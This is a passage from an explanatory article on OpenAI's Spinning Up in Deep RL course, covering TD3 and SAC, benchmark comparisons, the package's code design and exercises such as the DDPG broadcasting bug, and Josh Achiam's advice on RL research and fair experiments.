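The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.2. The program clips it to between −0.5 and 0.5, then clips the noisy action to the permitted range. Suppose the Q-function has a false spike that values a torque of exactly 0.30 at 20 and its neighbours at about 8. DDPG's policy would learn to choose that torque, and every target would use the false value. With smoothing, most of the sampled actions miss the spike, and the average target stays near 8. Real torques that differ slightly usually have similar effects, so the method loses little by treating them as similar. TD3 uses this noise only to compute targets and explores with separate noise, as DDPG does.

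TD3's policy loss is the same as DDPG's, with Q₁ as the function to climb.

### SAC: a reward for staying random

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, made the policy stochastic again and paid it for being random. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) appeared at about the same time as TD3, so it isn't a direct successor, but it also uses two Q-functions. It measures randomness by *entropy*:

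H(π) = E[ −log π(a|s) ]

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. SAC looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The coefficient α, or *temperature*, sets how much reward the agent should give up for a unit of entropy. With α = 0, the objective is the ordinary discounted return. With a positive α, an agent that has two equally good ways around an obstacle should keep using both. It also has less incentive to settle early on a mediocre solution, which is the weakness of VPG's exploration.

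The entropy bonus also enters the Q-functions' target:

y = r + γ(1 − d) [ min( Q₁,targ(s′, a′), Q₂,targ(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

In the earlier example, with estimates of 10 and 8, suppose α is 0.2 and the log-probability of the next action is −1.5. The target becomes

1 + 0.99 × (8 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 1 + 0.99 × 8.3 = 9.217

This is 0.297 more than TD3's target, because the policy chose a fairly unlikely action. For continuous actions, π is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. If the logarithm were +1.5, the target would fall to 8.623, which penalizes a policy that has become too concentrated.

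SAC takes the reward and next state from the replay buffer but samples the next action from the current policy. It has no target policy, and it does not add TD3's smoothing noise because the policy's randomness has a similar effect.

The policy itself is a *squashed Gaussian*:

a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s) × ξ )

Here ξ is standard normal noise, and tanh, a function with values between −1 and 1, keeps the action within the robot's limits. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.4, ξ = 1 gives tanh(0.9) = 0.72, and ξ = −1 gives tanh(0.1) = 0.10. Tanh pushes actions closer together near the limits, so the program corrects the log-probability by subtracting log(1 − a²) for each component a of the action.

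Writing the action this way is the *reparameterization trick*. If the program drew an action directly from the policy, it couldn't ask how that particular draw would change with θ. By drawing ξ first, it makes the action an ordinary function of θ, and can climb the Q-function as DDPG does. Haarnoja and colleagues chose the trick over the log-derivative method because its gradient estimates have lower variance. The policy maximizes

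average of [ min( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ) − α log π(a|s) ]

In the package's on-policy algorithms, σ is the same in every state, but in SAC the network computes it from the state. OpenAI reports that SAC failed when σ didn't depend on the state and asks the reader to work out why. One likely reason is that a robot needs precision at some moments, such as when a foot lands, and can experiment at others, so a single σ doesn't suit both.

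SAC is sensitive to α. Multiplying every reward by ten changes SAC's objective as if α were ten times smaller, though it leaves TRPO's step unchanged. In the first SAC paper, the researchers fixed α and scaled the rewards. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniformly random, and when they were too large, it soon became nearly deterministic and got stuck. They multiplied rewards by 5 on four tasks, by 10 on one humanoid robot and by 20 on another. The package's default of α = 0.2 corresponds to a factor of 5, so a student trying a very different task may have to change it.

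*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that removes most of this tuning. The designer sets a minimum average entropy, and the program raises α when the policy's entropy is below that minimum and lowers α when it is above. OpenAI acknowledges that practitioners generally prefer this version, but kept α fixed for simplicity. For tests, the package uses the policy's mean action, which usually scores better than a randomly sampled one.

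### What the 2018 experiments found

Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one million steps and ten random seeds per task. The table shows the highest average return on the four walking and running tasks. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. "Retuned DDPG" is DDPG with TD3's network design and hyperparameters but none of its three remedies.

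| Task | TD3 | DDPG | Retuned DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 3,306 | 8,577 | 1,795 | 2,347 |
| Hopper | 3,564 | 2,020 | 1,860 | 2,165 | 2,997 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 | 1,844 | 3,098 | 3,318 | 1,284 |
| Ant | 4,372 | 1,005 | 889 | 1,083 | 655 |

TD3 won all four by a wide margin. The remaining three tasks were easier and the algorithms performed more similarly on them, with the standard DDPG very slightly ahead on one.

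The reasons for TD3's lead differed from task to task. On HalfCheetah, better settings alone account for about five-sixths of the gain over standard DDPG. On Ant, those settings didn't help at all. The lead there came from the twin Q-functions, without which TD3's average return at the end of training fell from 4,185 to 850. Removing either the delay or the smoothing reduced TD3's return by more than a quarter on Hopper but by much less on the other three tasks. These results are good evidence that overestimation was an obstacle, though not on every task.

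The comparison with PPO covers only the first million steps, which favours algorithms that reuse data. The SAC column is a poor guide to SAC's performance because Fujimoto and colleagues tested an early version without twin Q-functions. They gave it one update per step, while SAC's inventors had used four, and noted that the newer version was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

The SAC papers instead rank SAC above TD3. Haarnoja and colleagues ran five seeds of each algorithm and found SAC about equal to the others on easy tasks and well ahead on the hardest. DDPG made no progress on Ant or on either humanoid, one of which has 21 action components. SAC also learned considerably faster than PPO, which needs large batches on such tasks. On the harder humanoid, the five SAC runs were much more alike than those of a deterministic variant without the entropy bonus, which suggests that the randomness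 itself makes training more stable. But each team got the best results with its own algorithm, so we can't tell from these papers whether TD3 or SAC is better.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC on real robots in their second paper on the algorithm. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, with no simulation beforehand. It had trained only on flat ground, but it could also walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve to a set position from camera images in 20 hours. When the researchers gave the network the valve's position directly, training took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO in an earlier paper on the same task. Saving that much time matters on a physical robot, though the two algorithms weren't tested side by side.

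### Where the three methods stand now

Researchers still build on this line of algorithms. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, treats DDPG and its descendants TD3 and TD7 as the canonical methods of their kind and bases its own work on TD3. According to the thesis, no method has proven consistently better than the others. On that view, SAC and TD3 can no longer claim to be the state of the art, as they did in 2018, but neither is obsolete.

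In robotics and control in 2025 and 2026, the choice of algorithm probably depends more on how easily a team can collect new data than on the old benchmark scores. A team that trains on a physical robot has the same reason to reuse data as the Minitaur researchers had. A team with a simulator that can run thousands of copies of its robot at once can collect new data very easily, and can use PPO without worrying much about how much data it needs. The package's versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC don't support parallel runs, so a student can't use them to see how much a fast simulator changes the comparison.

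### Why the course ends at PPO and SAC

OpenAI presents the six algorithms as two lines of research. The first starts with VPG, and TRPO and PPO keep its direct approach, which OpenAI considers stable, but are designed to get more improvement from each batch of data. The second starts with DDPG, which OpenAI considers as fundamental to this line as VPG is to the first. DDPG uses data very efficiently but is brittle, and TD3 and SAC add stability. OpenAI rated PPO and SAC, where the two lines end, highly on both stability and sample efficiency. Like the algorithms in the first line, SAC has a stochastic policy and explores by sampling actions from it.

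This plan works well for teaching because a student who has written DDPG can turn it into TD3 by changing a few lines, and SAC keeps the same buffer and almost the same Q loss. The trade-off between sample efficiency and stability is less strict than the course suggests. A single oversized step can ruin a VPG policy, so PPO's stability depends a lot on its safeguards as well as its objective. SAC performed similarly across five runs on a hard humanoid task, which shows that an off-policy method can be stable too.

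The case for ending the second line with SAC rather than TD3 is weaker, since neither clearly outperforms the other in the experiments. Familiarity may have played a part, since PPO came from OpenAI and SAC's inventors included Pieter Abbeel, Achiam's doctoral supervisor. But students also learn more from SAC, which introduces entropy, the reparameterization trick and a stochastic policy trained on old data. A course that stopped at TD3 would have given them the impression that off-policy learning of continuous actions requires a deterministic policy.

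## The code, the benchmarks and the exercises

OpenAI wrote the code for the six algorithms to be as simple as possible while still being "reasonably good", and kept the programs similar enough to show what the algorithms have in common. A student who compares the DDPG and TD3 files should find few differences beyond TD3's three changes to DDPG.

The six programs are almost self-contained, sharing code only for logging, saving, loading and running on several processors. The rest of PPO is in two files, an algorithm file with the training procedure and a core file with the neural networks and some helper functions. OpenAI kept the code as close to pseudocode as it could, so a student can match each line of the algorithm to a few lines of the program.

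Spinning Up repeats code across its algorithm files. Each file defines its own store of experience, even when two algorithms need nearly the same one. If a programmer finds a mistake like the one in the early VPG code, which saved each reward one step late, they have to look for it in the other files too, and again in the versions for the other neural-network library. Software engineers normally avoid this by writing shared code once, but OpenAI accepted the extra maintenance so that readers would not have to follow a calculation across several files.

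OpenAI names garage, Baselines and rllib as hard to learn from. These libraries serve researchers who already know the algorithms. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tianshou*, call RLlib's structure complex and attribute this to its support for training on many machines. Their own library, Tianshou, is close to the opposite of Spinning Up. It consists of interchangeable parts, such as a collector that gathers experience and a buffer that stores it, and a user can switch algorithms by changing a few variables. Once a programmer adds a technique to the shared code, every algorithm can use it. Weng and colleagues call the library friendly to beginners because a few lines are enough to start an experiment. But a beginner who wants to understand what happens inside one update has to follow it through several layers of code, which is the difficulty OpenAI wanted to remove.

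### From the buffer to the main loop

Every algorithm file begins with a class for the experience buffer. In PPO the buffer holds one epoch of data, and in DDPG it is the replay buffer. A single function then runs the whole algorithm. The PyTorch versions do the following, in roughly this order:

1. Set up the logger, fix the random seed and create the environment.
2. Build the policy and value networks.
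3. Create the buffer.
4. Define the loss functions, together with diagnostics such as PPO's estimate of the KL divergence.
5. Create the optimizers, which adjust the networks' parameters, and tell the logger what to save.
6. Define the update, which covers a whole epoch in PPO and a single gradient step in DDPG.
7. Run the main loop: act in the environment, update the networks at intervals, record the results and save the agent.

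The TensorFlow versions differ from the PyTorch ones mostly in the middle of the code. The package uses an old version of TensorFlow, in which a program first describes the entire calculation, with placeholders for the data, and then opens a session to run it. PyTorch works on the data directly, so its code is easier to follow line by line.

The network-building function is an argument of the algorithm function, so a student can try a different network without editing the algorithm. The package's own networks are simple and have no memory. They suit tasks such as cart-pole, in which the agent observes the full state as a short list of numbers, but not games it must play from images.

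OpenAI also removed differences unrelated to the ideas behind the algorithms. Public versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC tend to update their networks on different schedules, which makes them harder to compare. In the package, all three update at fixed intervals. TD3, for example, collects 50 steps of experience by default and then makes 50 updates.

A student can start any of the programs with one command. If the command contains several values for a setting, the package runs every combination in turn. One example script trains PPO on the cart-pole with three random seeds, two network sizes and two activation functions (the nonlinear functions between a network's layers), which makes 12 runs. OpenAI advises using several seeds because results vary so much between them. Each run saves its settings, its scores and the trained agent, which the student can watch perform the task. But the package cannot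 resume training a partly trained agent, so an interrupted run has to start again.

### The tricks OpenAI left out

To keep the code simple, OpenAI also omitted techniques that improve scores but are not central to an algorithm. Its main example is *observation normalization*, which none of the six programs uses. A robot's joint angle may vary between −1 and 1 while its joint velocity varies between −10 and 10, and the larger numbers can dominate the network's calculations. A program that normalizes observations keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each input. If the velocity has averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 3, the network receives a velocity of 8 as (8 − 2)/3 = 2.

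The on-policy programs also don't normalize the value network's targets. As a simulated robot learns to walk, its return might rise from 20 to 3,000, so the value network has to produce numbers 150 times as large as at the start. Normalizing the targets keeps them in a similar range throughout training. OpenAI removed the regularization terms from SAC, which are penalties in the original code that discourage extreme values.

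### The benchmark

OpenAI tested the programs on five MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Each run lasted three million steps, and the company used ten random seeds for every algorithm on every task. OpenAI's *Benchmarks for Spinning Up Implementations* gives the other settings:

| | VPG, TRPO and PPO | DDPG, TD3 and SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
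| Activation function | tanh | ReLU (negative values become 0) |
| Data per update | 4,000 new steps | 100 stored steps |
| Score | average return during training | average return of ten test episodes |
| How often | every epoch | every 10,000 steps |

The benchmark's design is better than that of many papers of the time. The PPO paper, for example, used three seeds per task. OpenAI had also improved the benchmark. An earlier version, which appears in a Chinese-language copy of the Spinning Up documentation, used only three seeds for the on-policy algorithms.

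The benchmark still didn't compare the two groups of algorithms on quite equal terms. The on-policy scores come from episodes in which the agent was still exploring, while DDPG, TD3 and SAC were tested without exploration noise. The plots also measure progress in steps of experience, not computing time. When Weng and colleagues timed their own versions, a million steps took 5.2 hours with SAC and 24 minutes with PPO, mainly because updating SAC's networks took more than four hours. A student who has a fast simulator and wants results quickly might reasonably prefer PPO, even though it looks worse on OpenAI's plots.

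OpenAI concluded that its DDPG, TD3 and SAC were roughly as good as the best reported results, and its VPG, TRPO and PPO were "overall a bit weaker". It published curves but no table of scores. Weng and colleagues read approximate values off the plots and listed them alongside results from other sources. The table shows the highest average return within the first million steps. "Retuned" DDPG is again the version the TD3 researchers ran with their own settings.

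| Algorithm and source | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Spinning Up | 11,520 | 3,150 | 4,250 | 3,980 | 42 |
| SAC, original paper | 10,400 | 3,370 | 3,740 | 3,720 | – |
| TD3, Spinning Up | 9,750 | 2,860 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 78 |
| TD3, original paper | 9,637 | 3,564 | 4,683 | 4,372 | – |
| DDPG, Spinning Up | 11,000 | 1,800 | 1,950 | 840 | 137 |
| DDPG, retuned | 8,577 | 1,860 | 3,098 | 889 | – |
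| PPO, Spinning Up | 1,670 | 1,850 | 1,230 | 650 | 120 |
| PPO, Baselines | 1,700 | 2,400 | 3,510 | – | 111 |
| TRPO, Spinning Up | 850 | 1,200 | 600 | 150 | 85 |
| TRPO, Baselines | 1,350 | 2,200 | 2,350 | – | 95 |

SAC did better than in its original paper on three of four tasks, which supports OpenAI's verdict on it. TD3 matched its paper on HalfCheetah but fell 13 to 20% short on the other three. The description of PPO as "a bit weaker" is fair for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where the package's version did about as well as the one in Baselines. But on Walker2d, PPO earned only about a third as much as the Baselines version, and TRPO only about a quarter.

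These comparisons are rough. Tianshou's *Benchmark* page warns that they can't prove which implementation is better, because the sources used different hyperparameters, numbers of seeds and scoring methods. Those differences alone may explain a 10% gap, but they are less likely to explain a threefold one.

The Swimmer results show the risk of choosing an algorithm based on a single task. Of the package's five benchmarked algorithms, SAC was the best on the other four tasks but the worst on Swimmer, where it scored about a third as much as PPO. DDPG was the best on Swimmer and close to the best on HalfCheetah, but far behind TD3 and SAC on Ant.

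### Can researchers use the code?

OpenAI gives differing advice on using Spinning Up's implementations in research. In the package introduction in *Spinning Up Documentation*, Achiam (2020) tells readers to be careful about using any of them for scientific comparisons. On the benchmark page, OpenAI says researchers can use the DDPG, TD3 and SAC implementations but should take TRPO and PPO from Baselines.

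Comparing a new algorithm only with the package's TD3 can be misleading, because that version scores 2,860 on Hopper, while the original scores 3,564. An algorithm that scored 3,200 would beat the package's version but not the original, so a researcher who used only the package for comparison could report progress where there was none.

According to the ICLR Blog Track, a series of posts attached to a machine learning conference, programmers have reorganized the PPO code in Baselines several times, and some versions may not reproduce the original results. A researcher who follows OpenAI's advice therefore has to choose a version and report which one they used.

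### How much the details matter in PPO

Studies published after the course came out show how much a program can gain from details that hardly appear in the description of an algorithm. In their 2020 paper on PPO and TRPO, Engstrom and colleagues found nine such details in the Baselines version of PPO:

- It scales the rewards and clips them to a fixed range.
- It normalizes the observations and clips those too.
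- It sets the networks' initial parameters in a particular way and uses tanh between layers.
- It lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks and limits the size of each gradient.
- It clips changes in the value network's predictions, much as PPO clips changes in the policy.

The package's PPO uses tanh but has neither the reward scaling nor the observation normalization.

Engstrom and colleagues then tested four of the details (reward scaling, the initial parameters, the falling learning rate and the clipped value predictions) in all 16 on-off combinations. They trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds and a range of learning rates for each combination, and kept the best learning rate. The first three details each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to test the other five details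 this way. Those five include observation normalization, the trick that OpenAI mentions most prominently, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the package's shortfall comes from leaving it out.

A second experiment led them to conclude that such details explain most of PPO's lead over TRPO. They ran both algorithms with and without the extra details, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. Adding or removing the details changed the scores significantly more than switching algorithms did.

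The same paper also qualifies the group's 2018 finding that the stripped-down PPO-M failed to keep the mean KL divergence low. In the 2020 experiments, with the best settings for each algorithm, PPO-M kept it within TRPO's limit, although the largest probability ratios still exceeded PPO's clipping range. The extra details still changed how the policy moved, as the divergence rose throughout training in PPO-M but peaked halfway and then fell in full PPO.

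Two years later, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) extended the list. The post begins with a fictional master's student who reads the PPO paper, finds it straightforward and soon has his own version working on the cart-pole. The cart-pole is a weak test, because a program can solve it with many details missing. The post lists 13 general details, nine for Atari games, nine for robots and other tasks with continuous actions, five for networks with memory, and one for tasks in which the agent makes several discrete choices at once. The count shows how much a paper can leave out, but the post is a guide to reproducing PPO and does not measure what each detail contributes.

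This research mostly concerns code from 2017, and library writers have since acted on it. By 2021, Tianshou offered normalization and similar techniques for all its algorithms, and its PPO scored 5,784 on HalfCheetah in a million steps, compared with 1,670 for Spinning Up's. Tianshou's hyperparameters also differed, so the techniques may explain only part of that gap. Researchers met the same difficulty with language models. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) catalogues details in OpenAI's early code that people often overlook.

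Even so, OpenAI was probably right to keep the code simple. At least 14 of the 37 details, those for Atari games and for networks with memory, don't apply to anything the package can do. With the other 23 included, a beginner would have struggled to tell the basic PPO algorithm from the additions meant to improve its results. Students also benefit from having a plain program to compare with their own. Someone whose bare PPO scores 1,200 on Walker2d might suspect a bug after reading the original paper, but OpenAI's curves show that this score is about what to expect.

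The weakness is that OpenAI names only a few of the missing tricks and doesn't measure the effect of any of them. It could have kept the programs as they are and added an exercise in which students add observation normalization to PPO and see how its performance on Walker2d changes. Students would have learned both the algorithm and how little of its performance the formula alone explains.

### The first problem set: writing parts of an algorithm

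The exercises come in two sets. In the first, students fill in missing parts of working programs. Exercise 1.1 is a function that computes the log-likelihood of actions under a diagonal Gaussian policy, which VPG, TRPO and PPO all need for continuous actions:

log π(a|s) = −½ [ Σ ( (aᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² + 2 log σᵢ ) + k log 2π ]

The sum runs over the k components of the action. For a single component with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, an action of 0.7 lies one standard deviation from the mean, and the formula gives −½(1 − 3.219 + 1.838) = 0.19. A checking program compares the student's function with a correct one on random inputs.

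In Exercise 1.2, the student writes a complete Gaussian policy for PPO. The checking program trains it for 20 epochs on InvertedPendulum, a version of the cart-pole with continuous forces. Training takes three to five minutes. The student passes if, during the last five epochs, the agent's average score exceeds 500 or the agent reaches the maximum score of 1,000.

Exercise 1.3 is harder. The student gets the TD3 program with its central mathematics removed, and has to write the loss functions and the calculations that feed into them. There is no automatic check, so OpenAI suggests testing the code with short runs of about ten minutes, using smaller networks and episodes of at most 150 steps. Within ten epochs, the score should pass 300 on HalfCheetah and reach the maximum of 150 on InvertedPendulum. The student can also run OpenAI's solution for comparison.

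These targets would catch a serious mistake but perhaps not a subtle one. In the TD3 paper's tests, removing the target smoothing or the delayed updates made relatively little difference on HalfCheetah, so a student who forgot one of them could meet the target and believe they had implemented TD3.

All the exercises except the first use MuJoCo, which at the time was free for students but required other users to buy a licence after a 30-day trial. OpenAI described installing it as optional, which was true for running the algorithms but not for most of the exercises. When the company reviewed the package in 2019, many users asked for more tasks based on open-source software. OpenAI made this one of its next priorities, but planned no further major updates after adding PyTorch.

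### The second problem set: seeing an algorithm fail

In the second set of exercises, students study what happens when part of an algorithm doesn't work. For Exercise 2.1, they train TRPO on Hopper for a million steps, giving the value network either 80 training steps per epoch or none. They run three seeds for each setting, and each run takes about ten minutes. In OpenAI's solution, the agent with a trained value network improves quickly, while the other gets stuck early.

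The solution shows the curves but doesn't explain them. Generalized Advantage Estimation provides a likely reason. If an untrained network predicts values close to zero everywhere, the advantage estimate reduces to

Âₜ = rₜ + γλrₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²rₜ₊₂ + …

Without a trained value network, the agent largely ignores rewards more than about 25 steps ahead, because the default settings give them little weight. It also lacks a state baseline, so it learns from noisier estimates.

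### A bug that produces no error message

Exercise 2.2 is the best in the package. The student runs DDPG on HalfCheetah with and without a bug, using three seeds for each version, and has to work out what is wrong without looking at the correct network code. OpenAI writes that bugs are the hardest part of RL programming because they are often silent, meaning the program runs normally but the agent learns badly or not at all. Achiam's essay has advice on finding them.

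The bug is in the shape of the Q-network's output. For a batch of n steps, the program stores the rewards as a list of n numbers, but the network produces its Q-values as a table with n rows and one column. The correct program converts this table into a list with the *squeeze* command, which the faulty program leaves out.

PyTorch and TensorFlow let a program add a list to a table, where most programmers would expect an error message. They do this through *broadcasting*, which repeats the numbers in both until their shapes match. If the list has n numbers and the table is a single column of n numbers, broadcasting treats the list as a row and produces a grid with n rows and n columns. With the package's batches of 100 steps, the program computes 10,000 targets instead of 100.

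Suppose a batch contains two steps, each of which ended its episode, with rewards of 1 and 3. No future reward follows, so the correct Q-values are also 1 and 3. If the network already predicts them, the correct loss is zero. The faulty program instead compares each prediction with both rewards, and gets these squared errors:

| | Reward of 1 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of 1 | 0 | 4 |
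| Prediction of 3 | 4 | 0 |

The average squared error is 2, so the program adjusts predictions that are already correct. It raises the first and lowers the second until both equal 2, where every squared error is 1. The loss has fallen from 2 to 1, so a student who watched only the loss would think that training was going well, even though both predictions are now wrong.

In general, the correct loss is

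L = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)², with zᵢ = rᵢ + γ(1 − dᵢ)q′ᵢ

where q′ is the target network's value for the next state and action. The faulty program computes

L = (1/n²) Σ Σ (qᵢ − zᵢⱼ)², with zᵢⱼ = rⱼ + γ(1 − dⱼ)q′ᵢ

The formula on OpenAI's solution page has qⱼ instead of qᵢ in the second loss. This must be a mistake, because the shapes in the code give qᵢ, and with qⱼ the loss in the example would be zero.

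For each step, the prediction that minimizes the faulty loss is

qᵢ = (average reward in the batch) + γ × (share of steps that did not end an episode) × q′ᵢ

An excellent action and a terrible one therefore get credit for the same average reward. If a robot falls, the program also adds some future value to the step that ended the episode. The policy loss is only an average of Q-values, so the extra dimension doesn't affect it. The policy is correctly trained to maximize the Q-function, but the Q-function contains almost no useful information.

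According to OpenAI, the faulty program fails completely on almost every task but learns something on HalfCheetah if it runs for long enough. OpenAI attributes this to unspecified details of the task that partly cancel the errors. One is probably that HalfCheetah never ends an episode early, so the program can't mix up steps that ended an episode with steps that didn't. An action's own reward also makes up one hundredth of the average in a batch of 100, which leaves a very faint signal. This partial success makes the exercise more realistic, since a programmer who sees slow learning is likely to blame the hyperparameters.

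As a bonus question, OpenAI asks whether any choice of hyperparameters would have hidden the bug. A batch size of 1 would, because a grid with one row and one column contains only the correct target. OpenAI also warns about this mistake in the documentation for writing custom networks, where the outputs of the value networks and TD3's Q-networks are marked "Critical: make sure to flatten this!"

After these five exercises, OpenAI challenges students to write the algorithms again from scratch or to work on one of the open problems in its "Requests for Research". Both are much harder than the exercises, in which students always start from a program that someone else has organized. They write a formula, a policy and a set of loss functions, but never a buffer or a main loop.

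## The essay on becoming a deep RL researcher

A student who finishes the exercises has filled gaps in other people's programs but has not yet built one or tested an idea of their own. Josh Achiam's essay is about those next steps. It starts with background knowledge, then covers writing algorithms, choosing a research project and testing the result. Achiam dated the essay 13 October 2018, almost four weeks before OpenAI released the course.

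### What to know first

Achiam asks readers to know random variables, expected values, standard deviations, Bayes' theorem, the chain rule of probability and importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. He also asks for gradients and, optionally, Taylor series from calculus. The package uses most of this math. For example, TRPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities is an example of importance sampling, and its update step is derived from Taylor approximations.

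The deep learning list is longer and includes topics the package doesn't cover, such as recurrent networks, which have a memory, and attention mechanisms, which language models depend on. Achiam doesn't expect students to know every architecture, but he wants them to feel confident writing a simple supervised learning program in a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. He treats classical RL algorithms and the theory behind TRPO as optional.

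One learner's experience suggests that gaps in deep learning are a bigger obstacle than gaps in mathematics. *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by a mathematics and physics graduate who had only a general idea of the structure of neural networks. The graduate thought Spinning Up's introduction made sense but was lost on reaching the exercises. After reading long stretches of two textbooks, one on RL and one on deep learning, the graduate read Achiam's essay and found it very useful.

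### Learning by writing the algorithms

Achiam's main advice is to write as many of the core algorithms as possible from scratch, each in the shortest correct version. He calls this "by far the best way" to understand how they work, and suggests five, in roughly this order:

| Algorithm | What it adds for the student | In the package? |
|---|---|---|
| VPG | the policy gradient | yes |
| DQN | Q-learning from a replay buffer | no |
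| A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) | several workers that gather experience at once | no |
| PPO, with clipping | several updates from one batch | yes |
| DDPG | a policy that climbs the Q-function | yes |

He estimates that the simplest versions take about 250 to 300 lines each, and a bare VPG only about 80.

A student who follows the essay has no solution from the course to compare with for DQN and A2C. OpenAI's Baselines library is an alternative, but OpenAI considered it hard to learn from. Achiam's list also leaves out TRPO, TD3 and SAC, half of the package's algorithms. The order still makes sense. DQN introduces the replay buffer on tasks with a few discrete actions, where the program can compare every action's Q-value, and DDPG later combines the buffer with a learned policy.

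Beginners who start with something complicated often lose weeks trying to debug it, and Achiam tells them to switch to a simpler algorithm and come back later. He also tells them to write single-threaded code before they try a parallel version. Debugging is hard mainly because most bugs in RL code are silent. The program may use the wrong equation, average over the wrong distribution or send data to the wrong place. Sometimes the only way to find the mistake is to read the code knowing exactly what each line should do.

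Much of that knowledge comes from papers. Achiam recommends reading the *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time, and the appendices, which often give the network sizes and other settings. But he warns against copying everything. The original DDPG paper used a complex network with batch normalization, but some of the best reported DDPG results came from simpler networks.

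For debugging, Achiam suggests tasks that an agent should learn quickly: the cart-pole, InvertedPendulum, FrozenLake (a walk across a small grid with holes in it) and HalfCheetah with episodes cut from 1,000 steps to 100 or 250. A run should ideally take less than five minutes on the student's own computer. Harder tasks come later, with runs of a few hours to a couple of days. He recommends testing on more than one task, because a program with a serious bug can still succeed on one, as the faulty DDPG in the exercises does.

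If the agent doesn't learn, Achiam advises students to assume there is a bug and search hard for it before they adjust the hyperparameters, because settings close to those in papers and standard code are probably not the problem. But a student who takes settings from a paper on a different algorithm could search for a bug that isn't there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained PPO on HalfCheetah with policy networks of different sizes. The average return was 2,201 with two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units, the size used in the DDPG paper.

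The LessWrong post describes a similar case. Its writer trained DQN to play the video game Pong with a discount factor of 0.99, and after a million frames and eight hours the agent was no better than random. With a discount factor of 0.999, it learned to return the ball. The change could plausibly explain the improvement, since a point scored 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999. But the writer seems to have run each setting only once, so the difference could also be luck.

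Achiam also tells students to measure everything. He looks at the average, spread, minimum and maximum of the returns, episode lengths and value estimates, along with the losses and a measure of exploration such as the policy's entropy. He recommends watching videos of the agent too. Henderson and colleagues report that an agent in the Swimmer task can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The package's best score on Swimmer was about 137, so a student who saw only that number couldn't be sure the agent had learned to swim.

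### Choosing a project

Once students are comfortable with the basics, Achiam suggests that they find a paper they enjoy, perhaps from the course's list of key papers, and follow its citations until they can see where the unsolved problems are. He describes three ways to frame a project:

| Frame | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Improve an existing method | a few months | The changes don't help, and nothing indicates what to try next |
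| Attack an unsolved benchmark | several months to more than a year | The benchmark needs a breakthrough, and the researcher makes no progress |
| Pose a new problem | no estimate | No benchmark exists, so the researcher has to design one |

He considers the first frame the most accessible for a novice. Students who have rewritten an algorithm have seen where it is brittle, which gives them ideas for improving it. His example of the second is the benchmark of getting an agent to play unseen levels of the video game Sonic as well as it plays the levels it trained on. A failed attempt at such a benchmark often produces insights for the next project. He has little advice on the third frame, because new problems "come up when they come up".

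The essay's advice steers beginners towards projects whose results are the hardest to test statistically. A small change to an existing algorithm usually produces a small gain, and small gains are the easiest to confuse with luck.

Achiam also asks students to check thoroughly that nobody has already tried their idea. If someone else publishes it first, students should finish the work properly and not rush out a half-tested version to claim credit.

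### Rules for a fair experiment

Achiam writes that a researcher has to beat the strongest existing method on a task to show that an idea works. He advises anyone who writes their own version of that method to spend as much time tuning it as they spend on the new algorithm, and to keep other differences small, for example by giving both networks about the same number of parameters.

Researchers can easily break this rule, even by accident. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. An algorithm that scored 1,000 would look like an improvement over two of them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also warns against comparing a new approach with untuned methods. Its case study of SAC and DDPG shows how flaws in an earlier experiment led to misleading conclusions.

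Achiam also tells researchers not to pick their best or most interesting results for the paper. Instead, they should launch new, final runs of every method and commit in advance to reporting whatever happens. He calls this a weak form of preregistration, the practice of fixing hypotheses before collecting the data to test them.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) shows why new runs are necessary. Its system uses a language model to evolve RL algorithms and keeps the candidate with the best score. That score is partly luck, because a lucky candidate is more likely to win. When the researchers reran the winning versions of PPO and DQN, the scores fell slightly on seven of nine tasks.

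The gap can be larger when researchers report each method's results differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied CURL, an Atari algorithm whose published score used the maximum reached during training. An older algorithm, DER, had seemed worse, but it did far better than CURL's published result when scored the same way.

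Finally, Achiam asks for an ablation of every new method. When a paper introduces three changes at once, only separate tests can show which of them help. Later research found that code details explained most of PPO's lead over TRPO, a kind of effect that researchers can miss without such tests.

### How many seeds are enough?

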